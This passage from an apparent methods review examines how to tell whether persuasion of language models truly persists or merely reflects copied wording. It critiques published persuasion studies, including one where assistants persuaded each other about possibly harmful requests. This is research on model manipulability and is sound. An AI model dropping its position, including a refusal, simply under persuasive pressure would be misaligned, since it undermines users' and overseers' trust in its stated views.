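The real stance effect is 20 points, but it is only 15 within each column of similar outputs, so the adjustment has removed a quarter of the effect and made that quarter look like priming. This happens because outputs with "livable" are mostly supportive whichever dialogue came before, and comparing them with each other hides part of the dialogue's effect.

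In other cases the bias could go the other way. Long answers, for example, may both repeat more of the dialogue and hedge more. The researcher would have to know all such causes to adjust correctly, and nobody does. Overlap between the dialogue and the test question doesn't have this problem, because the researcher sets it before the model writes anything. Adjusting for this overlap is fine, but varying it on purpose is better.

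### How many observations are there really?

The 7-point margin assumes 200 independent conversations per cell. If all 200 are about car-free streets, the margin applies only to that topic. A claim about persuasion in general requires many topics, with the topic as the unit of analysis.

Suppose the researcher spreads the 200 conversations per cell over 20 topics, with ten each, and calculates a stance effect for every topic. Some topics will move the model more than others. If the true effects differ between topics with a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance of the average is roughly

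15² / 20 + 3.5² ≈ 11 + 12 = 23

which gives a standard error of about 4.9 points and a 95 percent margin of about 10. With only five topics and the same number of conversations, the margin is about 21 points, partly because five values give a poor idea of how much topics vary. Thousands of extra conversations on those five topics would still leave it at almost 19. New topics help far more than new runs.

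One way to account for this is a *clustered bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole groups of related results at random and recalculates the effect each time. Zheng and Shi used one to check that their entrainment heads worked better on related types of fact than on unrelated ones. Pucci and colleagues compared rates with a test that treats each completion as independent. However, they had expanded a smaller set of sentences into more than a million by swapping vocabulary and adding phrases, so completions based on the same original may not be fully independent, and the test may understate the uncertainty.

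The scale of an effect also matters. Earlier figures from this experiment showed more priming of the prepositional frame in percentage points and more of the double object in relative terms. Pucci and colleagues also report *Cohen's h*, which stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, where a small change in points can be a large change in odds:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The average h for a matching prime versus a prime in the other frame was 0.17 for the prepositional frame and 0.19 for the double object, so the frames are practically equal on this scale. Three reasonable measures therefore give three different rankings of the same data.

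The same applies to stance results. Raising support from 90 to 97 percent adds 1.28 to the log odds, almost as much as the 1.38 added by the 32-point effect on the overlapping question. Publishing all four rates lets readers choose which scale to use when comparing the effects.

### When "no effect" is a finding

The wording effect on the disjoint question was 1 point, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the true effect could be as high as 8 points, which is most of the size of the stance effect. The experiment was therefore too small to show that priming had disappeared. A researcher can draw that conclusion only after ruling out effects large enough to matter.

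To conclude that there is no meaningful effect, the researcher must choose an *equivalence margin* before the run, which is the largest effect they would regard as negligible. The standard test supports that conclusion if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For a margin of 5 points, the interval must stay between −5 and +5. Here it runs from about −4.8 to +6.8, so the result fails the test.

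If the estimate stayed at exactly 1 point, a little over 400 conversations per cell would be enough. Because estimates vary from sample to sample, the researcher would need around 860 per cell to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true effect is zero. Most persistence experiments can't run that many conversations for every question, so it makes sense to reserve the claim for one or two questions.

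A nonsignificant difference after eight distractor turns is usually very weak evidence that a stance did not persist. Even convincing evidence of no wording effect would show only that vocabularies A and B had about equal influence.

### Switching off the heads that copy words

All the evidence so far comes from what the model writes, but with an open model a researcher can also change its internal workings. The most direct check would be to switch off the entrainment heads, identified beforehand using factual prompts unrelated to streets, and repeat all four conversations. If the wording effect falls and the stance effect stays, priming is a poor explanation of the stance effect. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether any damage to the model has the same result.

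No published study appears to have switched off attention heads during a persuasive dialogue. Some evidence suggests that doing so would leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. When Niu and colleagues switched off the 36 heads for country capitals, accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 percentage points. But those tasks use a few short examples, and none requires the model to keep track of an argument over ten turns.

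A fall in the stance effect would be much harder to interpret. Attention heads are the only part of such a model that carries information from one token to another, so both the words and the argument have to pass through them. A head that copies "livable" may also help to carry the claim that livable streets are closed to cars. The positive control is therefore essential, because if an instructed stance also disappears with the heads off, the operation has removed the model's ability to use its context.

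The size of the fall would also be misleading. Zheng and Shi divided the lead that the correct answer regained by the lead it had lost to the distracting text, so 1 means full recovery. Switching off the 80 heads found with a mixture of fact types scored 1.46 on average, so the correct answer regained 46% more than it had lost. In a stance test, an overshoot like this could make priming look responsible for more than it was.

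Liu and Chu designed their search to change the model less. It stops once the model's ordinary answer is more probable than the repeated sentence, and it penalises changes to the predictions the model makes with no added text. Stopping this early may leave some of the entrainment in place, so a stance effect that survived the treatment could still come partly from reused wording.

Narrower interventions may eventually work better than switching off whole attention heads. *The Intrusion Pathway* compares switching off heads with blocking only their attention to the added text. When the prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking eight copying heads' attention to the added text changed the correct answer's logit by only −0.026 to −0.145 across five models. A researcher could block a head's attention to the dialogue's slogans and leave its attention to the rest of the dialogue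 intact.

The same experiments suggest that switching off induction heads, which need a repeated token to trigger them, isn't enough to prevent copying. After the researchers removed that trigger, the copying heads kept 7 to 26 percent of their contribution to the copied token, while the induction heads kept −1 to 4 percent of theirs.

### Reading a stance from activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier on them, for instance to tell conversations that argue for the closure from those that argue against it. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two. But the classifier may only have learned to recognise words, which the activations also contain.

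A *words-only baseline* shows how serious this is. It is a second classifier that does the same job from the text alone, typically from word counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), counting words and pairs of adjacent words detected toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety rules with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. An activation classifier that scores 0.95 on toxicity may therefore have learned only to detect slurs. For sentiment, the baseline scored 0.83, compared with 0.97 for activations, because phrases such as "not bad" depend on how the words combine.

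*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of moral judgements, is the most useful template for a stance test. It first used pairs of sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier on the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, reached about 96 percent accuracy, but the words-only baseline reached 86 percent.

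Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 200 pairs in which the moral difference depends more on context. In one pair, the last loaf of bread goes to "the hungry stranger" or "the wealthy stranger". In another, someone lies to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The pairs fall into four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. The classifier was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words. It scored 84.8 percent on average, compared with 59.8 percent for the words-only baseline.

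Reblitz-Richardson takes this as proof that the model reads moral value from context. It is good evidence against the simplest alternative, a memorised list of words, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that has learned only to tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Such a classifier could transfer between the four types quite well, because "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant words, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant ones. The baseline couldn't, since it treats every new word as unrelated to the ones it has seen. The 25-point advantage may therefore partly measure how pleasant the words are.

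A fairer baseline would account for which words are similar. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a study of how models represent word classes, includes such a baseline, a classifier trained on the model's representation of each word before any layer has combined it with its neighbours. The researchers also retrained the classifier with a random label for each word. If it learned the random labels as well as the real ones, it must have been memorising words.

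Reblitz-Richardson describes three further checks, including one on paraphrases, but did not run them, and tested the context-dependent pairs only on the 1-billion-parameter model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran more of the checks that a stance classifier would need, although their classifier detects whether an answer is factually correct. They tested 11 models and kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. A classifier given only the length of the answer scored a near-useless 0.54. The activation classifier scored 0.926 on paraphrases that were not in its training data.

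It did much worse on other datasets. When it was trained on one set of questions, its average score on three others was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model, which is close to guessing. On a further set it scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so it was often systematically wrong. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. A stance classifier trained only on car-free streets would probably fail on nuclear power for the same reason, and its failure wouldn't show that the model had no stance on nuclear power.

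Choosing a layer where individual words are hard to recover doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that wording distorted the model's representations most often in the middle layers, where classifiers were also less accurate at identifying the original token.

In the crossed design of the car-free streets dialogues, the two sides within each vocabulary use the same words equally often, so a baseline that counts single words should score no better than chance. If it does better, the dialogues are not balanced. Pairs of adjacent words, such as "streets closed", can still reveal the side, so the classifier should be trained on the dialogues in vocabulary A and tested on those in vocabulary B, preferably on a topic it hasn't seen.

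Even a perfect classifier score would show only that the model represents which side the user argued, which a model that rejected the argument would also need to do. To look for adoption, the researcher could compare conversations with the same user messages, some where the model was persuaded and some where it was not, and check whether the classifier's score predicts the answer to the disjoint question.

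In *steering*, the researcher shifts the activations along the direction that the classifier found and checks whether the answers change. Cho and colleagues moved the error rate of Qwen2-7B by 9.1 percentage points this way, while a random direction moved it by 0.8. This shows that the direction plays a part in producing answers, but not that it represents only correctness. A direction that raised support for the closure might also represent agreement with the user or a cheerful tone. Applying the same steering to unrelated questions would reveal at least the broadest of these alternatives.

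## Published persistence results checked against these controls

Three published studies of persuasion describe their methods in enough detail to compare with these controls. Geng and colleagues measured how often a debate, a persuasive conversation or a long text changes a model's answers. *Understanding Persuasion in Long-Running Agents* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a changed answer lasts and whether persuasion affects later work on an unrelated task. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can be talked into and out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

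| Control | Geng and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test question in new words | Partly, for behaviour | Not for opinions, but the later tasks are unrelated | No |
| Conversation without persuasion | No | Yes | No |
| Distractor turns | None | Eight, before the last opinion question | None |
| Wording removed from the context | Only from reading material | No | No |
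| Same claim with the stance reversed | No | Only as an instruction | No |

### Ten rounds with an assistant that disagrees

Geng and colleagues paired assistants from different model families on questions where they disagreed. Half of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let artists perform in a square before two of their permits are approved. The other half were possibly harmful requests that one assistant would answer and the other would refuse. In the debate condition, each assistant argued for its own side. In the persuasion condition, one assistant tried to change the other's position with a single technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. After ten rounds, the researchers asked the original question again.

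The table shows how often each assistant changed sides. The persuasion figures are for the technique based on information.

| Model | Stated belief, debate | Stated belief, persuasion | Behaviour, debate | Behaviour, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

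The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, so some of these answers might have changed anyway. If a model answers yes to a dilemma 60 percent of the time, two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of the time, even without persuasion. Chance can produce at most 50 percent this way, so it can't explain GPT-5's 72.7 percent unless the researchers happened to select questions where GPT-5's first answer was one it rarely gives. But chance could produce the 24 to 27 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B.

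The researchers also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. GPT-5's ratings moved an average of about 29 points away from its original side after both kinds of conversation. Ordinary drift towards the middle could explain some of that, since a rating that starts near one end has more room to move in the other direction, but 29 points would be a lot of drift.

GPT-5 probably did respond to the conversations, but the cause is less clear. The final question repeats the original wording and asks for a reason before the choice, so the model can reuse phrases from the conversation on its way to an answer. But after a debate, the context also contains GPT-5's own arguments, which should have pulled it back towards its original side if repeated words were all that mattered. That makes repetition a weaker explanation for the debate result, although GPT-5 may have conceded early and then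 repeated its opponent's case for several rounds.

Geng and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the possibly harmful requests and was more likely to convince its partner that a request might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's shift may therefore be greater caution about a single request, which is a narrower change than a new moral position.

None of this shows persistence, because the researchers asked the final question immediately after the conversation. They leave how long these shifts last for future work.

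### What counts as behaviour

For the moral dilemmas, the behaviour question puts the model in the position of the person who has to decide, such as a city official who can let the artists perform, make them scale the performance down or stop it. GPT-5-mini then classifies the answer by which of two opposing statements it supports. Its prompt includes the question and the answer but not the earlier conversation, so the conversation's phrases can't influence the classification directly.

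The question repeats most of the dilemma, including the "loud spoken-word pieces" and the complaints from neighbours, so it is far from lexically disjoint. The judge also has to fit three possible decisions into two categories. In the published example, the model approves the performance with a long list of conditions, and the judge counts this as support. If the conditions had been slightly stricter, the judge could have put nearly the same decision in the other category.

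The tasks for political topics reuse much less wording from the earlier conversation. In one, the model works at a border checkpoint and must decide whether to admit a French business traveller with missing documents. It denies entry, and the judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an officer with no opinion on immigration policy might also turn the traveller away because the job requires it. Running the same task after a neutral conversation would show how often the model denies entry without an induced stance.

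The results also suggest that the behaviour measure is noisy. For both GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, between 36.7 and 43.9 percent of decisions changed under every persuasion technique the other assistant used. The choice of technique had a statistically significant effect on stated belief but not on behaviour.

A separate experiment without a persuader shows a similar pattern. The models either read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched those texts on the web, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

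| Model | Stated belief, reading | Stated belief, research | Behaviour, reading | Behaviour, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |

Research changed only 1.7 percent of GPT-5's stated beliefs, while reading changed 13.5 percent. Its behaviour changed equally often after both, probably because about a tenth of its decisions on these tasks vary from one attempt to the next. If so, GPT-5's survey answers are much more stable than its decisions, and reading did change some of those answers.

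After conservative texts, GPT-5's answers became 7.2 percentage points more conservative overall, and after progressive texts they became 1.4 points more progressive. Claude 4 Sonnet's answers moved 4.5 points in each direction. Context length alone can't explain movement in opposite directions. However, conservative and progressive books differ in vocabulary as well as argument, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two as a crossed design would.

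The net changes are also much smaller than the headline rates. With both kinds of text weighted equally, 13.5 percent of GPT-5's answers changed but the average net movement was only 4.3 points, so about a third of the changes must have gone against the politics of the text.

### Hiding the most relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the sentences most closely related to a survey topic caused the shifts after reading. Theirs is the only one of the three studies that tested the effect of removing wording from the context.

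They used an embedding model to compare every sentence in a text with the survey topic. They replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 most similar sentences with a note that the content had been redacted, and gave the rest to Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The test used three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten survey topics. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after each masked text:

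| Sentences masked | Grok 4, conservative | Grok 4, progressive | DeepSeek-V3.1, conservative | DeepSeek-V3.1, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 53.4% | 6.7% | 27.8% |

If the most relevant sentences had caused the shifts, the percentages should decrease from the top of each column to the bottom. Grok 4's shift after conservative texts stayed about the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 16.7 percent of its answers after the full conservative texts and 10.0 percent after the full progressive ones, so masking 200 sentences appears to have reduced one shift and increased the other.

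These results count against the simplest priming explanation, that a model changes its answer on gun control because the text keeps mentioning guns. The evidence is weak, though, because each percentage is based on only about 30 answers, from three texts and ten topics. DeepSeek-V3.1's drop from 16.7 to 6.7 percent would mean a change from five answers to two. With a sample this small, even a fairly large effect of masking could go unnoticed.

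Grok 4 changed 53 to 90 percent of its answers in this test but only 27.2 percent in the full reading experiment. The researchers may have chosen topics and texts that shifted the model easily, so the result might not apply to others.

Masking 200 sentences of 20 words each also leaves 95 percent of an 80,000-word text in place. A book that argues for tradition and against state power does so in almost every chapter, so its sentence frames, its tone and most of its political vocabulary remain. Because the embedding model selected sentences to mask by meaning, it could have missed sentences that only shared words with the answer options.

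The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which the model read only the most relevant sentences. They conclude that these sentences didn't change its answers as much as the full text did. Grok 4's results for conservative texts are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It changed 76.7 percent of its answers after reading ten sentences and 90.0 percent after reading 50, about as many as after reading the rest of the text. The relevant sentences therefore seem sufficient for most of the shift but not necessary for it.

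Geng and colleagues attribute the shifts to the framing that builds up over the whole text. This is plausible, but Grok 4 might instead change its answers on these ten topics after reading almost anything. Giving it an unrelated text, such as one about botany, would have tested that. The masking test used only reading material, so it doesn't show whether repeated wording contributed to the shifts after debate and persuasion.

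### Changing an answer and keeping it

Of the three, only Jeong and colleagues test persistence directly. Their persuasive message is a single sentence of at most 28 words. In three commitment steps, the agent then says whether it agrees with the new position, restates it in its own words and names a consideration it would apply if the topic came up again.

These steps make the result harder to interpret. Because the original message is so short, the agent itself probably wrote most of the text in its context that supports the new position. The final opinion question also repeats both opposing claims word for word, with the same labels, so the agent can stay consistent by copying its earlier answer. The eight distractors are better designed, because they are general-knowledge questions drawn at random from a public collection and are unlikely to return to the dialogue's topic.

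The "persisted" rate combines two things, because an agent has to change its answer and then keep the new one. The published percentages allow a separate calculation for each:

| Model | Changed at first, no tactic | Changed at first, with a tactic | Kept the change, no tactic | Kept the change, with a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 80% | 85–91% | 64% | 73–77% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 38% | 46–51% | 85% | 87–94% |
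| llama-3.1-8b | 87% | 66–81% | 99% | 99–100% |

The last two columns are percentages of the agents that had changed their answer. Each range covers the five persuasion tactics.

Llama-3.1-8b kept nearly every change it made, with or without a persuasion tactic, so its persisted rate of 86.73 percent without a tactic is almost no evidence of whether persuasion lasts. The tactics also made the model less likely to change its answer in the first place.

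This high baseline, in which agents switched without a persuasive argument, has at least two possible explanations. If the agents without a tactic also went through the commitment steps, being asked to commit to a position could have been enough to make them adopt it. If they only answered the same question several times, then llama-3.1-8b usually switches when asked again. The first explanation seems more likely, because gpt-4.1-nano also changed its answer in 80 percent of trials without a tactic, and few models are that unstable when a question is only repeated.

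The results for the other two models are better evidence. Persuasion raised the persisted rate of gpt-4.1-nano from 51.5 percent to between 63.3 and 69.4 percent, and that of mistral-nemo-12b from 32.7 percent to between 41.8 and 45.9 percent. The rate for mistral-nemo-12b rose mostly because more agents initially changed their answer. For gpt-4.1-nano, the changes also seem to have lasted better, although an agent that changes its answer only after an argument may differ from one that changes it without one.

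A fair estimate is therefore that persuasion raised the persisted rate by 9 to 18 percentage points in these two models, far less than the raw rates suggest. This increase could still reflect a stance, copied answers or the agent's own restatements. Asking the last question in new words with new labels would have been an easy way to narrow down these explanations.

### Two baselines for one result

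Jeong and colleagues gave three groups of gpt-4.1-nano agents a research job, such as finding ways to quit smoking. One group started straight away, one first read a persuasive message on an unrelated subject, and one first had a neutral exchange of matching length. The neutral group also went through commitment steps, so extra turns can't explain a difference between it and the persuasion group.

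| Average per research task | No added content | Neutral content | Persuasive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Searches | 2.51 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| Pages visited | 4.62 | 4.22 | 5.24 |
| Different websites | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Persuaded agents spent 56 percent longer on research than agents given neutral content, but only about 15 percent longer than agents given no added content. About 22 of the 34 seconds between the neutral and persuasive groups come from the neutral content making agents faster. The pattern is even clearer in the number of websites used. Persuaded agents appear to have used 16 percent more websites than the neutral group, but slightly fewer than agents given no added content.

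Jeong and colleagues use the neutral conversation as their main baseline, and they report that neutral content itself changes behaviour. But they use only one kind of neutral content, which evidently made agents finish sooner. With several neutral conversations on different subjects, they could have seen whether this happens after any conversation or only after that kind.

Persuasion did make a difference compared with both baselines. The increases in time, searches and pages over no added content were statistically significant, if small. The more important question is whether these increases depended on the agent adopting the stance. The researchers divided the 750 agents in the persuasion group by whether they had changed their opinion:

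| Average per research task | No added content | Not persuaded | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 83.1 s | 97.9 s | 94.8 s |
| Searches | 2.51 | 3.02 | 3.19 |
| Pages visited | 4.62 | 5.18 | 5.28 |

Activity rose by nearly the same amount in both groups. Agents that rejected the argument also worked longer, so the argument itself or the commitment steps explain the increase better than the new stance does. The researchers also combined results into broader scores for coding and web research, and found no significant difference between persuaded and unpersuaded agents in any of the three models.

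Some evidence points the other way. With the evidence-based tactic alone, persuaded agents made an average of 5.32 searches and unpersuaded agents made 3.25. The gap was similar when a different model wrote the persuasive messages. In a smaller experiment on moral judgments, however, unpersuaded agents searched more, by 7.23 to 5.32. These comparisons can't show cause and effect, because the agents' own responses determined which group they were in. The change in direction between experiments is also consistent with chance differences between small groups.

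An automated judge (GPT-5-mini) rated the finished reports from 1 to 5. Persuaded agents scored 0.20 lower overall than agents with no added content, and unpersuaded agents scored 0.10 lower. Showing the judge only the task and the report was a good precaution, but a difference of a tenth of a point is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Does the similarity check rule out reused wording?

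Jeong and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, to compare each persuasive claim with the instructions for the later task. The average similarity was 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.067. They conclude that the persuasion was irrelevant to the task.

The conclusion is reasonable as far as subject matter goes, since a claim about university tenure has little to do with quitting smoking. But related prompts averaged only 0.110, just 1.3 standard deviations higher, so a low score doesn't distinguish very well between related and unrelated tasks.

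The check also leaves out most of the text that could prime the agent. It covers the claim and the task instructions but not the agent's own restatement of the claim, which stays in the context while the agent works. It doesn't measure shared sentence frames or tone, and it doesn't apply to the persistence test, where the final question repeats the claims exactly.

The model could still have reused wording from the persuasive message, even though the message wasn't shown a second time, because the first copy was still in the context. Replacing the conversation with a reworded summary would have guarded against this better.

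Reused words probably don't explain the web results. An agent writing about nicotine patches has little reason to use the vocabulary of university tenure, and repeating a word or two wouldn't make it visit more pages. The most likely confound there is a general effect of the earlier conversation on the agent's effort. Reused wording is a much more serious concern for the opinion question.

### Believing and disbelieving the same claim

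In a separate experiment, Jeong and colleagues skipped the persuasion and put an instruction directly before the research task. All three versions contain the same claim:

- The belief version opens with "You believe the following claim" and asks the agent to act consistently with that belief.
- The disbelief version opens with "You were exposed to the following claim, but you do NOT believe it" and asks the agent to act consistently with its disbelief.
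- The neutral version mentions earlier exposure to the claim, adds "You have NOT formed a belief about this claim" and asks the agent to proceed normally.

This is the closest any of the three studies comes to reversing the stance while keeping the same words. The belief and disbelief versions contain the same claim and give the agent nearly the same advice about letting its attitude influence how it weighs trade-offs.

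| Average per research task | Belief | Disbelief | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3.18 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Pages visited | 4.38 | 5.24 | 5.27 |

Agents instructed to believe the claim made 26.9 percent fewer searches and visited 16.9 percent fewer pages than the neutral group. Agents instructed to disbelieve it behaved almost exactly like the neutral group. The words of the claim can't explain the difference, because they appear in every version. The difference in searches between belief and disbelief (p = 0.004) would remain significant after correction for the six measures in the comparison, but the difference in pages visited (p = 0.015) would not.

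The remaining wording is slightly unbalanced, because only the disbelief and neutral versions contain "exposed" and a capitalised "NOT". Agents given those two versions behaved alike. An emphatic negation might make an agent more careful, and so search more, whatever the claim says. Rewriting the disbelief version without a negation, for example as "You reject the following claim", could test this.

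It is also unclear why believing something about university tenure should make an agent search less for ways to quit smoking. If the content of the stance matters, agents that believe a claim should behave differently from agents that believe its opposite. The study could test this with its existing pair of opposing claims, that social media platforms "should be liable" for harmful posts and that they "should not be liable". If both prompts began with "You believe the following claim", they would differ in little except the side taken. If both groups still searched less, the cause would be the instruction to believe something and not the particular stance.

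The belief group made 3.18 searches, which is 27 percent fewer than the neutral group but about 27 percent more than the 2.51 made by agents with no added content. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the baseline. All three instructions seem to have increased searching, and the belief instruction increased it least. The comparison between belief and disbelief doesn't depend on either baseline.

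Even a perfectly balanced version would not test persistence, because the researchers state the stance outright immediately before the task and tell the agent to act on it. The experiment is more like a positive control, which shows that an explicitly stated attitude can affect an unrelated task. The persuasion experiment would have to show that an argued stance has the same effect, but its persuaded agents made more searches, not fewer.

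### Naming the answer in the argument

Tan and colleagues used a method called DuET-PD to test nine models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. Over three turns, the user argued for a wrong answer if the model had first answered correctly, and for the right answer if it hadn't. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again and, like Huang and colleagues, left that check out of the conversation history.

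The model could still copy the answer from the user. Every persuasive message begins by stating that the correct answer "is actually" a particular option, giving its letter and full text. By the final check, the target answer has appeared three times in exactly the same form as in the question. Contextual entrainment and induction heads could both raise the probability of that answer.

One condition shows how much this opening sentence achieves by itself. In the "repetition" condition, the user names the answer and gives no reason at all. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer after three turns:

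| Models | Answer named without a reason | Answer named with an argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 32.2% | 34.1–40.9% |
| Seven open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 76.0% | 65.8–76.0% |

For the open models, none of the six kinds of argument worked better than just naming the answer, and emotional appeals did about 10 points worse. Without the repetition condition, the arguments would have appeared to change three quarters of the answers. In the two GPT-4o models, evidence and logic added 8 to 9 points, so the content of the argument mattered there, but most of the effect remained without it.

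The repetition condition doesn't isolate the effect of repeated wording, because a user who insists that an answer is correct is also making a claim. A model might defer to the user without copying the user's words, and Chen and colleagues found that models follow a user's opinion even when it describes the answer in different words. The researchers could separate deference from copying by adding a condition in which the user mentions option B just as often without endorsing it.

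One result suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues further trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of both resisting false claims and accepting true ones. On safety questions, false claims then changed only 14.0 percent of its correct answers, down from 94.2 percent. True corrections still changed 70.3 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 71.7 percent before. Both kinds of message named the target answer in the same way, so after training the model's response evidently depended on which answer the user named.

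GPT-4o's headline figure is 27.3 percent accuracy on knowledge questions after three misleading turns, but the model answered only 55.9 percent correctly before them, so it kept almost half of its correct answers. The researchers also checked each answer straight after the persuasive message, with no distractor turns, so the changes they found may not have lasted.
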